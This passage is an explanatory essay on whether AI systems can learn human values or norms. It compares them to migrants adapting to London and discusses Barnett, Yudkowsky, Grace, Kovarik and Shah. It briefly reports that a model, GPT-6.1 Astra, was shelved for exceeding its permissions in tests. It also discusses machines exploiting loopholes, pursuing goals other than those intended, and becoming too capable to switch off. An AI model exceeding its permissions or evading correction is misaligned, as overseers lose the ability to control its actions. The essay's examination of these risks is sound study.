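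This would explain why people sometimes change their values after a move, a conversation or a book. Millidge also thinks feelings spread between ideas that people often hear together, which would explain some propaganda. If a newspaper mentions a new policy next to the word "freedom" often enough, readers who love freedom may warm to the policy without hearing an argument for it. Presumably the same method could influence a machine that learned values this way.

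If Millidge is right, a machine that learns from human writing should form humanlike concepts of value more or less automatically, and he thinks GPT-4 had already done so. He hopes machines could follow the values people profess more faithfully than people do, because they wouldn't have the human drives that conflict with those values. But he describes his account as highly speculative, and he doesn't think the concepts are enough. Developers would still have to get a machine to pursue them, and keep it from exploiting loopholes in them or dropping them as it improved itself. He is least sure how to get a machine to pursue them. Although he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how much biology matters, he too regards motivation as a serious problem.

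Second-generation British Bangladeshis in London remained more collectivistic than their non-migrant neighbours. This could be because early family life shapes the brain in ways that words don't. It could equally be because they had heard about family duty all their lives, so the finding doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Does understanding values solve the problem?

According to the traditional argument, aligning AI systems, or getting them to pursue what people want, will be hard because human values are complex and fragile. Anyone who tries to write them all down will leave something out, and the omission could be disastrous. If the description doesn't mention boredom, for instance, a powerful machine might create a future in which the same pleasant moment repeats for ever.

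Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, doubts that a system that learned values from examples would leave out consciousness. She thinks only a person listing values by hand would make that kind of mistake. She points out that nobody would describe a human face by hand if they could train a system on examples. Someone writing by hand might forget to mention nostrils, but a trained system's faces, though imperfect, would usually have them. She expects learned values to have similarly small errors.

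Grace also thinks small errors are most dangerous if a machine takes over the world suddenly and keeps its values forever. If machines gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them. Companies and political movements already have goals that don't match everyone else's, but laws and social pressure keep most of them roughly in line. The danger then depends on whether people can correct machines faster than the machines gain influence, and Grace says she hasn't seen much analysis of this.

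One objection to the comparison with faces is that a machine might search for the flaws in what it has learned. Suppose a system rates plans, and one plan in every 10,000 is harmful but gets top marks. Someone who asks it about ten plans will almost never see one of these. But an agent that searches through a million plans will find about 100. If the only other top-rated plans are ten excellent ones, ten out of every eleven top-rated plans are harmful. The system is equally accurate in both cases, so the danger comes from how many plans the agent searches.

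#### Barnett's argument

*Alignment by Default*, an essay by John Wentworth, argues that any system good enough at predicting the world must contain a model of human values, because those values affect what people do. The hard part is finding that model and making it the system's goal. Language models may have made it easier to find, since people can ask them about human values.

After OpenAI released GPT-4, Matthew Barnett built on this possibility in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He discusses an old story by Yudkowsky in which a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and a genie throws her out of it. GPT-4 wouldn't make the genie's mistake, because it generally does what people mean rather than what they literally say.

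Barnett accepts that Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) never expected advanced machines to lack an understanding of human values. His argument is about the separate problem of producing a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is. Understanding values isn't enough to provide one, because a machine might lie or stay silent. GPT-4 does answer, and Barnett judges its answers nearly as good as an ordinary person's. He concludes that MIRI's researchers should think alignment somewhat easier than they used to, although he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

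Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people approve of. In his view, giving a machine accurate beliefs is straightforward in theory, but shaping what it wants is hard. He mentions the complexity of values because it makes the right goal a small target that a machine is unlikely to hit by chance.

A commenter put Barnett's side of the argument in terms of length. Designers may no longer need to describe human values to a machine, because they can tell it to ask a language model what is good. This resembles Byrnes's distinction. At 20 words per rule, the list of 500 London norms would take 10,000 words, while "ask the model what Londoners would accept" takes seven. The shorter goal is presumably easier to install.

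Another commenter objected that "dial a random number and ask whoever answers" is just as short, and nobody thinks telephones have solved alignment. Others thought the comparison unfair, because a stranger is slow, knows nothing about the situation and may be less intelligent than the machine calling, whereas a language model could be part of the machine and follow its reasoning. That advantage only helps if the machine wants to act on the answer, since a machine that doesn't care what is good can ignore a language model as easily as a stranger.

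People can understand a purpose without adopting it. In a research agenda that Barnett quotes, MIRI observes that people who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction don't suddenly object to contraceptives. Training could similarly produce a machine that knows exactly what its developers intended but wants something else.

#### Knowing or caring?

Nobody has a good test for whether a language model cares about anything. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 may only predict what moral people would say, but he thinks it more likely that its training generalised in the natural way, as one would expect of a person. A commenter asked what evidence there is that models merely predict human preferences and don't share them. That is a fair question for sceptics, but optimists can't show that models do share them either. Researchers can at least look at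 what migrants do when nobody is watching, though even then it's hard to rule out habit.

Vojta Kovarik, another commenter, granted that current models do care about people's preferences. In his view, the problem was always how to make *powerful* systems care robustly. Such a system must learn to do what people want rather than just win their approval, without other goals getting in the way. It must also keep caring when it runs for a long time and searches hard for ways to succeed. Kovarik would become more optimistic if developers could build models that users couldn't trick into misbehaving, even without extra filters.

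Kovarik's standard is more useful than asking whether a model "really" cares, because developers can test parts of it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after it tended to exceed its permissions in tests. The model seems to have fallen short of Kovarik's standard, whether or not it understood what its users wanted. That doesn't refute Barnett, whose argument was about how well models judge outcomes rather than how they act on long tasks. But it suggests that better judgment won't automatically make a model behave well.

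People in this debate also use "human values" in two senses. The phrase can mean what people say they value when asked, which GPT-4 reproduced fairly well. It can also mean what humanity would conclude after much more knowledge and argument, which no one can look up. Learning values in this second sense would be as hard as making new discoveries in ethics, which no migrant has had to do. Barnett argues that a machine with a limited job, such as curing cancer without hurting anyone, doesn't need to learn these. The success of newcomers is evidence only about values in the first sense, so it is more relevant to machines with limited jobs than to one that would decide humanity's future.

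### Norms instead of values

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, has proposed a more modest target: AI that follows norms. He divides the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do, and expects ordinary AI research to make progress on the first. Catastrophes happen when a powerful system hasn't learned what not to do, and norms contain much of that knowledge. Someone who hires a cleaner doesn't put "don't break the vases" in the contract, because both already know it. A machine that followed such norms wouldn't have learned how to create an ideal future, but it could help people with research and decisions while they stayed in charge.

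Shah thinks learning norms is more feasible for machines than learning values, because people do learn their society's norms but struggle even to say what their values are. The studies of newcomers support him, since newcomers seem to learn local rules much faster than they change their values. It is also easier to check whether a machine follows a norm than whether it has the right values.

Machines could infer some norms from the state of the world. If a busy house has a clean carpet and an unbroken vase, its residents probably take off their muddy shoes and walk carefully around the vase. Shah also sees promise in research on "ad hoc teamwork", in which a program must join a team it has never practised with, for example in simulated football. The program is a bit like a new employee, although so far the teams have had simple shared tasks rather than customs.

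Norms would also let designers avoid assuming that what people want can be captured by a utility function, a score for how desirable each outcome is. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers typically describe a system that has learned the wrong goal as having a different utility function from the one people intended, and the remedy is then to make the two match. But a Londoner's norms rule out some ways of spending an afternoon and leave her free to choose among the rest, without specifying which outcome is best. Shah regards this as an attraction but also a difficulty, because current methods mostly train systems to maximise something, and it isn't obvious how to express norm-following in that form.

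#### When following the norms isn't enough

A machine that follows norms too literally could do harm. If a flat is on fire and someone inside needs help, a robot that obeys the rule against entering homes uninvited might wait outside. People know that the rule doesn't apply, because they understand what it is for. So a machine may also have to learn something about the values behind norms, which would make Shah's target more ambitious than it first appears.

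Norms also assume that everyone has roughly human abilities. In most places, people may say more or less what they like, and others welcome it if it's interesting. Among humans, this usually does little harm. But a machine with a superhuman understanding of attention might talk so absorbingly that listeners neglected everything else, without breaking any existing norm. Similarly, anybody may write a polite letter to a politician, but there is no rule for a machine that writes ten million of them in a few hours, each tailored to its reader.

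People would want new norms for such machines, and they might need them quickly. Shah agrees that powerful AI could change technology so fast that norms fall behind. He thinks a machine with fixed norms would very likely find harmful actions that those norms don't forbid. A machine whose norms changed as fast as the world did might be fine, but he thinks it's too early to say. Hadfield (2025) also argues, in *Alignment is social*, that a fixed document, such as the constitutions some developers write for their models, isn't enough. Human societies depend on shared judgments that keep changing, and she thinks AI systems should be able to adapt to them. This is another reason to prefer the machine whose goal is to follow London's norms over the one with 500 rules.

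But keeping up with a society's norms is only as good as the norms are. A machine that followed the norms of a slave-owning society would have helped return people who escaped slavery. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, think it far from obvious that AI should align with human preferences, partly because some humans are sociopaths and sadists. A migrant who doubts local customs can refuse to take part, and sometimes persuades others. A machine that always followed the norms couldn't do that, but one that overruled them whenever it disagreed would be hard to control.

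Studies of ordinary migrants reveal little about how a machine would behave if it became too capable for anyone to punish or switch off, because hardly any migrants were ever in that position. Most newcomers who follow norms live among people who can fire them, avoid them or stop inviting them. A machine beyond punishment would have even more freedom than the UN diplomats who could ignore parking tickets, and its good behaviour would depend entirely on its own goals.
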